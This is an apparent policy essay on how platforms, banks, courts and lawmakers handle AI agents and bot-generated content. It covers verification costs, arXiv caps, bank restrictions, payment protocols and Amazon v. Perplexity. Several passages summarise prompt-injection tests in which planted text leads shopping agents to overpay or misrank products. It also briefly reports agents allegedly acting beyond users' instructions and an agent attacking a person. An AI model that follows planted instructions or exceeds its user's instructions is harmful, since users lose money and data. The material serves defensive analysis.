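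Verifying an account still costs little on some sites. Particle's *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts*, a short summary of research in *Science*, puts the price at about 8 cents on X and about $3 on WhatsApp with an American number.

If the FCC had accepted only one comment per verified phone number, the effect would have depended on who was attacking. At 8 cents per number, the 19-year-old's 7.7 million comments would have cost $616,000, which would surely have ended the project. The industry campaign's 8.5 million comments would have cost $680,000, adding only 16% to its spending. At $3 per number, the campaign's comments would have cost $25.5 million, six times its whole budget.

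### arXiv's cap of two papers a month

arXiv is a free archive where scientists post papers before journals review them. Volunteer moderators check each submission before it appears, and arXiv seldom removes a paper afterwards, so almost all of its control comes before publication. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, adds that the September papers produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

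From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up far too much of the moderators' time (Gault, 2026). In the preceding year, arXiv had already stopped accepting most review articles in computer science, required new authors to find an established one to vouch for them, and announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop.

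Despite the author cap, submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Growth over the previous two years had averaged about 2.8% a month, so the cap did not visibly reduce the total.

This doesn't prove that the cap failed, because most scientists were never going to submit three papers in a month. If 100 people had been sending ten papers each a month, the cap would remove 800 papers, or 2% of September's total. That is less than one month's ordinary growth, but it could noticeably reduce the moderators' work. A better measure is how many hours moderators spend on rejected papers, a figure arXiv could publish.

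The cap is also fairly easy to evade. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so a large group can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. A paper mill would need more accounts to do this, and each new author now needs another person's endorsement, which is harder to buy than a phone number.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to how much time volunteers have. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory may now go from question to result in days, and rejected papers count towards the limit too. This objection would be fair against a permanent rule, but Boboris calls the cap a stopgap. As a stopgap, it delays such a researcher by a few weeks, and they can post the paper elsewhere in the meantime.

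### Rules on disclosure and fake reviews

Lawmakers have mostly regulated deception and left platforms to limit volume. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, bans using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Clear disclosure is a complete defence, and platforms have no duty to look for bots. The law would not have covered any of the three cases above, because the FCC comments concerned a regulation rather than an election, the Zurich researchers weren't selling anything, and MJ Rathbun disclosed that it was an AI agent.

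The FTC's rule on reviews, in force since October 2024, bans businesses from writing, selling or knowingly buying reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. It explicitly covers AI-written fakes. The maximum fine is the same as under the BOTS Act, and the rule is probably just as weak against sellers abroad. It generally doesn't make a site liable for fake reviews it only hosts, although the site is often best placed to see that forty reviews came from one computer.

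Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader, and most of it has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems that talk to people must make sure those people know they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to give providers until 2 December to do this for systems already on the market by August. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

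The Act's duties on people who use AI systems exclude personal, non-professional activity, so a hobbyist whose agent attacks a stranger may have no duty to disclose, even though the company behind a commercial chatbot does. Marks in text are also easy to lose, since a person can paraphrase a paragraph or run it through a second model.

### Anonymous speech and help with writing

If labels don't work, the obvious next step is to ask everyone who posts for proof of identity. The main argument against this, which predates AI, is that anonymity can protect people from retaliation. In the early 1990s, Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out leaflets against a school tax without her name on them. The US Supreme Court overturned the fine in 1995, partly because people with unpopular views may have good reason to fear retaliation. A nurse who reports unsafe staffing has the same reason,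 and might use an AI model to rewrite the complaint so that nobody recognises the style.

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify commenters' identities. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular services, Nate and Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, finding no clear fall in illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign sites. The harm from identity checks therefore has to count against any benefit, especially since the theft of an identity number is hard to undo.

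Rules against AI-written text would also catch people who need help with writing. Someone with dyslexia may dictate a rough review and ask an agent to tidy and post it. An immigrant may do the same with a comment on a planning proposal. Style-based detectors are a poor way to separate these people from spammers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 English essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which on average wrongly labelled 61% of them as AI-written. The FTC's approach is better here because the test is whether a real customer had the experience, regardless of who typed the words.

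### Limits on reach and rate, or proof of identity

A site can also limit how many people see a post. A forum might show a new account's first posts to 20 people instead of 500, and widen the audience if nobody objects. A thousand fake accounts would then get 20,000 views instead of 500,000. Restricting an honest newcomer by mistake would do little harm, because the site would still publish the posts and the newcomer would lose only some early attention. Rate limits have much the same advantage.

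| Case | AI label | Cap per account | Limited reach | Proof of identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC, industry campaign | Senders would have lied | Weak if accounts cost cents | No effect | Strong if each named person had to confirm |
| FCC, 19-year-old | Sender would have lied | Strong if accounts cost anything | No effect | Strong |
| Reddit experiment | Strong if obeyed | No effect | Weak, since one reader was enough | Fewer accounts, but the same false stories |
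| Attack on Shambaugh | Already present | No effect, since one post was enough | Some effect | Operator traceable |

Limits on how much an account can post and how many people see its posts are suited to spam, bulk reviews and papers with little substance. Sites can apply these limits today without knowing who or what is posting, but they do little against a single libelous post or a convincing lie. Proof of identity helps more in those cases, mainly by letting the victim find someone to sue, but it harms every honest person who needs to stay anonymous.

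Less restrictive rules could provide part of that benefit. An agency that accepts comments under real names could ask each named person to confirm the comment, which wouldn't affect anyone who wants to comment anonymously. A code host or blog platform could let agents publish only from accounts with a verified contact, and disclose that contact only on a court's order. Shambaugh would then have had someone to write to on the first day. An operator could escape this rule by hiding that an agent was posting, but MJ Rathbun's operator didn't hide it. Personhood credentials, if anyone builds them at scale, could let sites cap the number of accounts per person without learning anyone's name.

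## What tests and incidents show about agents that handle money

Banks check customers' documents before opening an account, but they can't always tell whether a customer or a piece of software has just logged in. On 22 October 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that large US banks had detected outside AI agents operating inside customer accounts. In most cases, the customers had given the agents their usernames and passwords. Sharing them breaks most banks' rules, even though nobody has stolen anything.

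### What the banks saw in October 2026

The most alarming parts of the report come from unnamed sources, who said that banks had found agents in accounts, that some agents had contacted call centres, and that some seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Mills names Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo as banks trying to contain the risk, but doesn't say that each had found an agent in an account. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) adds that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

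A Morgan Stanley spokesperson denied part of this account, saying the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", while sources said it had begun to block outside agents. Both statements could be true, since a bank can block agents as a precaution and may not call an agent rogue if a customer authorized it.

According to Mills's sources, many banks can't tell whether a user directed what an agent did. One executive said the bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to tell an agent with permission from one without. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* explains that this is hard because software that uses the customer's phone, internet address and login looks like the customer. This also weakens the claim that agents exceeded their instructions, because a bank that can't see the instructions doesn't know whether the customer asked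 the agent to ring the call centre.

Rick Wurster, chief executive of the large US broker Charles Schwab, said that the firm might see a particular AI agent try to log in 30 to 50 times a week, and that it blocks those attempts (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). That is very few for a firm with tens of millions of accounts. Wurster concludes that clients have little interest in giving agents their logins. But the count includes only agents that Schwab's systems recognise, so it would also be low if most agents ran on customers' own computers and went unnoticed.

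### From shared passwords to read-only access

In one week in October, JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Schwab said that outside agents could not move customers' money, as PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports. The banks still let authorised services read balances.

An agent with the customer's password can do whatever the customer can do. With a read-only connection, the customer typically logs in on the bank's own page and chooses which accounts to share. The bank then issues a token, a code that gives access only to those records, and the customer can cancel it without changing the password. Budgeting apps such as Quicken already have this kind of access. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that Muse connects to accounts through Plaid, a financial technology company, to show users their balances, transactions and investments.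 This is a working example of delegation because the bank knows what the customer has permitted and can enforce those limits.

Other financial firms allow more than reading:

| Firm | What an outside agent may do | What the firm refuses |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Read data through open banking providers | Logins with the customer's password |
| Citigroup | Read data through certain open banking providers | Logins and transactions |
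| Schwab | Trade through connections that Schwab controls | Moving money |
| Scalable Capital (Germany) | Analyse portfolios and place trades that the user approves | Payments and withdrawals |
| Robinhood | Trade shares and make card purchases without approval of each one | – |

Read-only access stops a confused or hijacked agent from emptying a customer's account, but the agent can still leak the customer's salary, debts and medical payments.

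Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents from moving money. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) cites a report in which the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that agents could move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3–5%. The average American checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost the banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. Banks could also lose contact with customers, who may open their AI agent instead of their bank's app, a consultant warns in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*

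A bank concerned only with safety could treat an agent's transfer to the customer's own savings account at another bank differently from a payment to a stranger. It would still need to check those transfers, because thieves sometimes open accounts in their victims' names. Banning agents from making either kind of payment protects the bank's low-interest deposits as well as the customer. Bank of America's stated position is narrower than a ban. It wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and it is working with agent developers to decide who would be liable for a bad payment.

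US regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu, and their published guidance on banks' own AI follows a similar principle. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, suggests that controls should be stricter where an agent's failure would have more serious consequences. It notes that a simple program allowed to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. BNN Bloomberg's *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that banks are also tightening controls on their own agents.

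### Four failures that banks call "rogue"

An agent might lose a customer's money because a thief is behind it or because it misread an honest request. Knowing whose agent it is would help much more with some of these failures than with others.

If a thief buys a stolen password and has a well-known agent log in with it, the agent's signature is still genuine. The bank learns which company runs the agent, and that company can close the thief's account, but the money may already be gone. Refusing every agent until the customer has approved it through the bank's own app would help more. The thief could still log in without the agent, as an ordinary customer would, so the bank would still need its usual fraud checks.

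Agents can also cause harm by misunderstanding instructions, with no criminal involved. In January 2025, OpenAI's system card for Operator, an early browser agent, described a trial, run before the company added safeguards, in which the agent made 13 errors across 100 ordinary tasks. Eight were easy to reverse, and the others included ordering the wrong food and setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. The error rate is out of date because current agents are far more capable, but proof of identity would not have prevented any of those mistakes. Identity does help to settle who should pay afterwards, which is still an open question. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether large banks unfairly leave such losses with customers.

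Verification doesn't help against prompt injection, because the agent, its operator and its user are all genuine. If the attacker has the money sent to a new account, the bank is more likely than the agent to notice.

Identity is most useful against a dishonest operator, because a card network can expel an operator it knows by name and a victim can sue that operator. This works only if the operator can't return under a new name, so registration has to cost money or require documents. It also assumes the operator wants to be recognised, and criminals who break into a shop's systems have no reason to register their agents. Hong describes a Cloud Security Alliance note on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them.

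### How easily planted text changes an agent's behaviour

AI companies have measured prompt injection for about two years, and the results depend a lot on the setting. In August 2025, Anthropic tested a browser agent on 123 cases and reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November 2025, it had reported about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a different browser test.

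Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports less reassuring results for agents that operate a whole computer through its screen. With extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. When the attacker could try up to 200 times, attacks succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages correspond to 11 and 8 out of 14, so there were probably few scenarios. The same model resisted every attempt in a coding test.

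For shopping, the result for repeated attempts matters more than the single-attempt rate, because an attacker can practise on their own copy of a public agent and then post only the text that works. Anthropic has released much stronger models since February, so current agents may well do better. But OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, would probably never be fully solved.

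In shopping tests, an attack can succeed without anything seeming to go wrong. *AgentLAB* (2026) tested attacks that work through many small steps. In one example, an agent asked to buy an inexpensive shirt found two for about $14. After reading repeated sales talk planted in search results and on product pages, it bought a $49.99 shirt instead. When nobody had tampered with the pages, agents in the same tests chose almost the cheapest suitable item. The planted text typically moved them to options two to three times as expensive.

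*Who Pays the Price?* (2026), another set of tests for web agents, counts an attack as successful if a fake review leads the agent to buy the product the attacker wanted. It counts the task as disrupted only if the agent buys nothing, buys something clearly unrelated or otherwise fails to finish the job. An attack can therefore succeed without disrupting the task, since a user who asked for headphones and received the attacker's choice of headphones would have no obvious reason to complain.

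An agent can also fall for an ordinary scam with no hidden text. In August 2025, the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and asked Perplexity's Comet browser to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs, Comet filled in the user's saved address and card details and completed the purchase. In others, it treated the shop as suspicious or asked the user to finish the checkout.

These tests all measure how easily an agent is misled, not how often someone tries to mislead it. If one purchase in 1,000 involves text planted to mislead the agent and 1% of those attacks succeed, a million purchases would include ten manipulated ones. If sellers start planting such text in one listing in ten, the same success rate would produce 1,000 manipulated purchases. Payment firms could measure how often this happens better than laboratories can, by asking a random sample of users whether their agent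 bought what they wanted.

### What Google's signed mandates prove

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the problem that new payment protocols are trying to solve: a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, published in September 2025, records the authorisation in signed messages called mandates. In its original design, a purchase goes roughly like this:

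1. The user tells the agent what to buy. If the user won't be present at checkout, they sign an intent mandate, which might read "running shoes, size 8, no more than £90, by Friday".
2. The agent searches and fills a basket. The shop signs the basket, which commits it to the items and the price.
3. If the user is present, they see the basket on their own device and sign it, creating a cart mandate. If they are absent, the agent relies on the intent mandate.
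4. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was there to approve the purchase.
5. In a dispute, the shop and the bank can compare the signed records with what the shop delivered.

AP2 makes it hard to alter an order after the user has signed it, and hard for the user to deny having signed it. The signed order is a much better record than an agent's chat history, but the signature doesn't show that the agent chose well.

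*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested an AP2 shopping agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model. In one attack, text planted in product descriptions changed how the agent ranked the products. In another, the agent disclosed a different user's data while retrieving payment credentials. The first attack changed the rankings before anybody signed the mandates, so the mandates were cryptographically valid but didn't match what the user wanted.

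*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) extends the work to a newer version of Google's sample code, with 1,544 scenarios that include both attacks and harmless cases. Some attacks promote one product or demote its competitor. Others add an unrequested item, raise the price or redirect the payment. The paper also proposes a defence, but the researchers refined their attacks only against the undefended system, so an attacker who had studied the defence might do better against it. A real shop or wallet may also have checks that the sample code lacks.

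Whether the user is present makes a big difference to these attacks. A careful user could catch a raised price or an extra item, since either should appear in the basket they sign, but they wouldn't see a demoted competitor there.

### Visa's and Mastercard's agent schemes

Visa and Mastercard apply their controls to the card rather than the order. Both give the agent a token in place of the card number, so that a thief who copies the token can't simply use it to shop elsewhere. The user limits what the agent may spend.

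Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, also lets a shop recognise approved agents. Visa vets the agent, and the agent signs its requests using a method built on Web Bot Auth. The shop can check the signature and see whether the agent is there to browse or pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives each an "agentic token" tied to both the card and the agent, so the customer's bank can see that software made the purchase. Meta and Sierra, a customer service company, are developing a protocol nicknamed Poppy, which would cover an agent's identity and its user's permission for tasks beyond payments.

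These schemes deal well with dishonest operators and stolen card numbers, but they are weaker at controlling what the agent buys. In an ordinary card payment, the bank sees the amount and the merchant, but usually not the items. It can therefore enforce "no more than £90 at this shop", but not "running shoes, size 8" unless the shop also sends the order details.

### Stablecoin payments by software

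Software can also pay without a card or a bank account. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched a payment protocol called x402 in 2025. When an agent requests a weather forecast, for example, the site replies with a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that sum, usually in a stablecoin, and the agent sends it with a second request. The site or a payment company checks the authorisation and submits it to a blockchain, and the site delivers the forecast.

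This is convenient for purchases of a fraction of a cent, where a card fee would exceed the price. It can also work without either side knowing who the other is, and nobody has a general duty to return the money. The most reliable limit on losses is the wallet's balance. An agent with £5 in its wallet can lose at most £5, so a small prepaid wallet may be safer than a card with no cap, but a wallet that holds someone's savings is much worse.

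### One purchase through three gates

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a laptop charger. The user has capped spending at £60 per purchase and £150 per month, has limited the agent to one well-known marketplace, and must approve each order on their phone.

A suitable charger costs £14, but a seller has planted text in the reviews, and the agent chooses a £50 charger of about the same quality. The price is under the user's £60 cap, and the marketplace is on the approved list, although an outside seller supplies the charger. The phone shows "Laptop charger, £50, arriving Thursday", and the user approves it. Every signature is valid and the purchase looks normal to the bank, but the user has overpaid by £36.

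The three gates are much better at stopping larger mistakes:

| What goes wrong | Spending cap | Merchant limit | User confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay £600 | Stops it | No effect | Stops it if the user reads the price |
| The agent finds a fake shop | Limits the loss to £60 | Stops it | Weak, because the order looks normal |
| The agent orders ten £50 chargers separately | Stops it after three | No effect | Stops it if the user notices the repetition |
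| The agent overpays by £36 | No effect | No effect | Works only if the user knows the usual price |
| The agent sends the user's address to a stranger | No effect | No effect | No effect, since there is no order to approve |

If the same trick worked on 100,000 users, they would lose £3.6 million in total, but few would lose enough to complain. A lower cap would help a user who knows what chargers cost, but people often use an agent because they don't want to research prices. The confirmation could also show that a similar charger costs £14. The marketplace or the wallet would have to supply that comparison, because an agent misled by the planted text may also misreport the alternatives.

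The case in the last row needs a different control. The agent's operator could withhold addresses and card details from the agent until it reaches an approved checkout. The bank and the card network can't do this because they see only the payment.

### Whether users read what they approve

The usual objection to confirmations is that people approve them without reading. Some evidence for this comes from programming, where agents often ask before they run a command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. But most of those requests were probably fine, so users may have read them before approving.

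In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. Programmers can do this because they see code appear on a screen, but someone whose agent shops overnight has no similar way to follow its work.

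People pay attention to some warnings. In a 2013 study of more than 25 million browser warnings, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings in Chrome and Firefox. But they clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates. These often appear on harmless sites, so false alarms seem to make people less likely to heed warnings here, as they do in power stations.

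This suggests that agents should ask for confirmation less often. In an invented example, a user reads 30% of requests if the agent asks about every purchase, but 80% if it asks only about new sellers and unusually large sums. Three-quarters of harmful purchases fall into those two groups, and the user catches every harmful purchase they read about. Asking every time would then catch 30% of harmful purchases, and asking selectively would catch 60%. Selective requests would still catch more if the user read only half of them. However, a seller could keep its prices just below the threshold for large sums to avoid triggering a request.

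According to PYMNTS, consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase. Banks could require that permission but rely on it less, for example by also delaying an agent's first payment to a new seller. The wallet or bank should write the confirmation itself from the shop's signed order, so that a hijacked agent can't describe a £500 payment as a £50 one.

A platform could find out how many people read confirmation messages by occasionally showing a test confirmation with an obviously wrong price and counting how many users approve it. It would have to tell users in advance that it runs such tests and make sure no money moves. The approval rate would give a direct estimate of how much a confirmation gate is likely to stop.

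## What courts and lawmakers say about shutting agents out

Spending caps and confirmations matter only once a site has let an agent in. Amazon has spent the past year trying to keep out an agent from the AI search company Perplexity, and its lawsuit against the company is the main American test of whether the law will help sites exclude agents. A bill in the US Senate would require large platforms to admit agents that meet certain conditions.

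### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this after the release. The Assistant shopped there anyway, without sending a name that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

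To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of losses in a year. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney, who had earlier indicated that it was a close call, found that Amazon would probably succeed and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it just before it was due to start.

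On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the order. Writing for the panel, Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, concentrated on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. When a Comet user asks for a kettle, for example, the process goes like this:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
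2. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on what to do next.
3. The browser, on the user's own computer, sends the request to Amazon.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither. Perplexity is a company, but on the evidence so far its servers never contacted Amazon's. The panel therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. It added that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts should resolve any ambiguity against liability. On Amazon's reading, a user who asked the Assistant to buy something might have been an accomplice to a federal crime.

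The panel also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but a shopper who chose to use an agent might well blame the agent for that. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

The panel was right about which computers contacted each other, but control matters too. If I tell a friend over the phone exactly which buttons to press, I have a lot of control over what happens without touching the keyboard.

 

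Perplexity's servers likewise choose the Assistant's next step. Smith left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains entry. Smith also said the ruling did not set general legal rules for AI agents.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and a software industry association supported the request, MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports. The association argued that the ruling left "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent's actions. The court refused the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

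Both of Amazon's claims are still pending, because the panel judged only how likely they were to succeed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon has since amended its complaint and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. If Amazon can prove that, it could matter a great deal, because the ruling depends on how Comet communicates.

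### Agents that run in the cloud

The ruling may not protect an agent whose browser runs in its operator's data centre, because in that case the operator's computers do contact the site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns developers that agents that don't go through the user's computer carry more legal risk. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, gives similar advice.

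Local agents are harder for sites to recognise than cloud-hosted ones, so the lawyers' advice encourages even developers with nothing to hide to choose the design that gives sites less information.

### How the ruling differs from earlier scraping cases

| Case | What the software did | Login needed | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016) | Caused messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook told the company to stop | Yes | Liable |
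| hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022) | Copied public profiles | No | Probably no violation |
| Meta v. BrandTotal (2022) | Passed on data that Facebook had already sent to users | Yes | No liability for this browser extension |
| Amazon v. Perplexity (2026) | Directed the user's browser | Yes | Probably no violation |

hiQ copied LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which workers might leave. The Ninth Circuit found that opening a page available to everyone probably isn't access "without authorization". That argument would not have helped Perplexity much, because Amazon accounts need a password. Perplexity won because the user, who had a password, was the one going in.

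Power Ventures was the bigger obstacle. That company also had its users' permission, but the Ninth Circuit held that it needed Facebook's too. Judge Chesney applied the same rule to Perplexity. The 2026 panel replied that the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether Power was authorised. The distinction is fair but narrow, and a cloud-hosted agent might well be treated like Power.

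hiQ's victory didn't last. Ropes & Gray recount that the trial court later found hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

### What a site can still do

None of these rulings requires a site to serve an agent. A site can still put pages behind a login, limit requests, look for signs of automation and close accounts. Amazon blocked Muse the month after it lost to Perplexity. Under the Perplexity ruling, Amazon can also regulate access through its terms of service.

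Contracts are easiest to enforce against people who have agreed to them. In 2024, a federal judge in California held that Meta's terms did not prohibit the data company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. A shopper with an Amazon account has agreed to Amazon's terms, but the company that built the shopper's agent may not have.

Amazon could enforce its terms against shoppers instead. Wu points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that those terms let Amazon close the accounts of people who use agents in breach of them, but nothing in the court record suggests that it has closed any over the Assistant. Amazon has a reason to avoid this, since closing an account loses Amazon a customer, whereas an order against Perplexity would have removed the agent and kept the customer.

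Wider use of such terms would also burden ordinary people. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), worries that people could face serious legal risk if they don't check each site's rules before visiting. But he also sees why the law might support a site owner who has clearly refused access.

A site could also sue for trespass to chattels, or interference with someone's property, in this case a server. The California Supreme Court held in 2003 that unwanted emails weren't trespass unless they damaged the computer system or impaired its working. An agent making one purchase is unlikely to do either, but a crawler that overloads a small site might.

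### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. It went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes four main parts of the bill: a right for users to delegate to agents, a duty on platforms to admit those agents, duties on the agents themselves, and registration with the FTC.

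The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would apply to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, although details may differ in the introduced bill. A user could appoint an agent to handle purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user". The platform would have to provide an interface for agents, and if its own agent had one, it would have to give rival agents an equivalent.

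An agent's provider would have to register with the FTC first, possibly by vouching for itself. The draft counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so a hobbyist with OpenClaw would apparently need to register before using the interface. Agents would also have to:

- protect the user's data and not use it for advertising or profiling
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and not benefit at the user's expense
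- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records that the user can ask to see
- get the user's specific permission before handing authority to another company's agent.

No contract could waive these duties. The FTC could remove a provider that broke them. A platform could refuse agents that were unregistered or repeatedly helped with fraud. A platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to tell the FTC why and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could appeal. Platforms could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access.

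The draft makes verification a condition of access across the covered platforms, but it doesn't rank payments, bookings, publishing and scraping. An agent that posts a restaurant review would go through the same basic registration as one that spends $2,000. The FTC could introduce a ranking later by adding special terms for particular commercial settings because of their privacy, financial or safety risks.

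The bill's coverage is also uneven. Most restaurants and small forums fall far below the threshold of 50 million customers, and a crawler collecting training data isn't acting for a user. Large banks might be covered, because the draft includes personal finance services. If so, the bill could conflict with their refusal to let outside agents move money.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, the technical protections the draft relies on aren't yet in place. The draft gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days after enactment to identify or write standards for delegation that users can limit and revoke. But platforms would have to publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days, before those standards were due.

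Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill sends agents through a separate entrance and doesn't deal with agents that control a user's browser, as Comet does. An unregistered agent could therefore try the ordinary entrance, and the site would again have to detect it.

### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

The bill's main gap is that it doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how users, sellers, platforms and providers should share a loss. Suppose a user asks for "a good hotel in New York", expecting to pay $300, and the agent books a $900 room that can't be cancelled. The FTC might penalise the agent's provider for ignoring the user's reasonable expectations, but the user could still owe the hotel $900. Davis Wright Tremaine use a similar example to show this gap.

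Under a uniform law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract that no person has reviewed. The law lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's automated system, but it offers much less to a user whose own agent made the mistake.

European payment law goes further and shows that a law can require access and assign losses at the same time. Since 2018, banks in the European Union have had to let licensed companies read account data and start payments if the customer agrees. If a payment started this way turns out to be unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first, so the customer doesn't have to work out whose software failed. The bank can then recover the money from the other company if that company was responsible. This still wouldn't cover the hotel room if the user had authorised the payment.

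### Regulators' positions on agents

US policy on bank data is unsettled. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share a customer's data free of charge with companies the customer had authorised. In 2025, the bureau began to reconsider the rule, including who may act as a customer's "representative" and whether banks may charge. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while it reconsiders. The rule covers access to data and wouldn't give an agent a general right to move money.

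The FTC has treated AI as subject to ordinary consumer law. Lina Khan, then its chair, said in 2024 that there was "no AI exemption" from existing laws. That principle makes it hard for a company to blame its software for deceiving a customer, but it doesn't determine whether an agent's operator or its user is responsible when both acted honestly.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones, such as the duty on firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In January 2026, it opened a review of how AI, including more autonomous agents, could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond.

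Singapore's guidance comes closest to ranking actions. Its voluntary framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, advises organisations to consider whether an agent can only read or can also change things, and whether its actions can be reversed. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no separate category for agents.

### Whether safety gates protect incumbents

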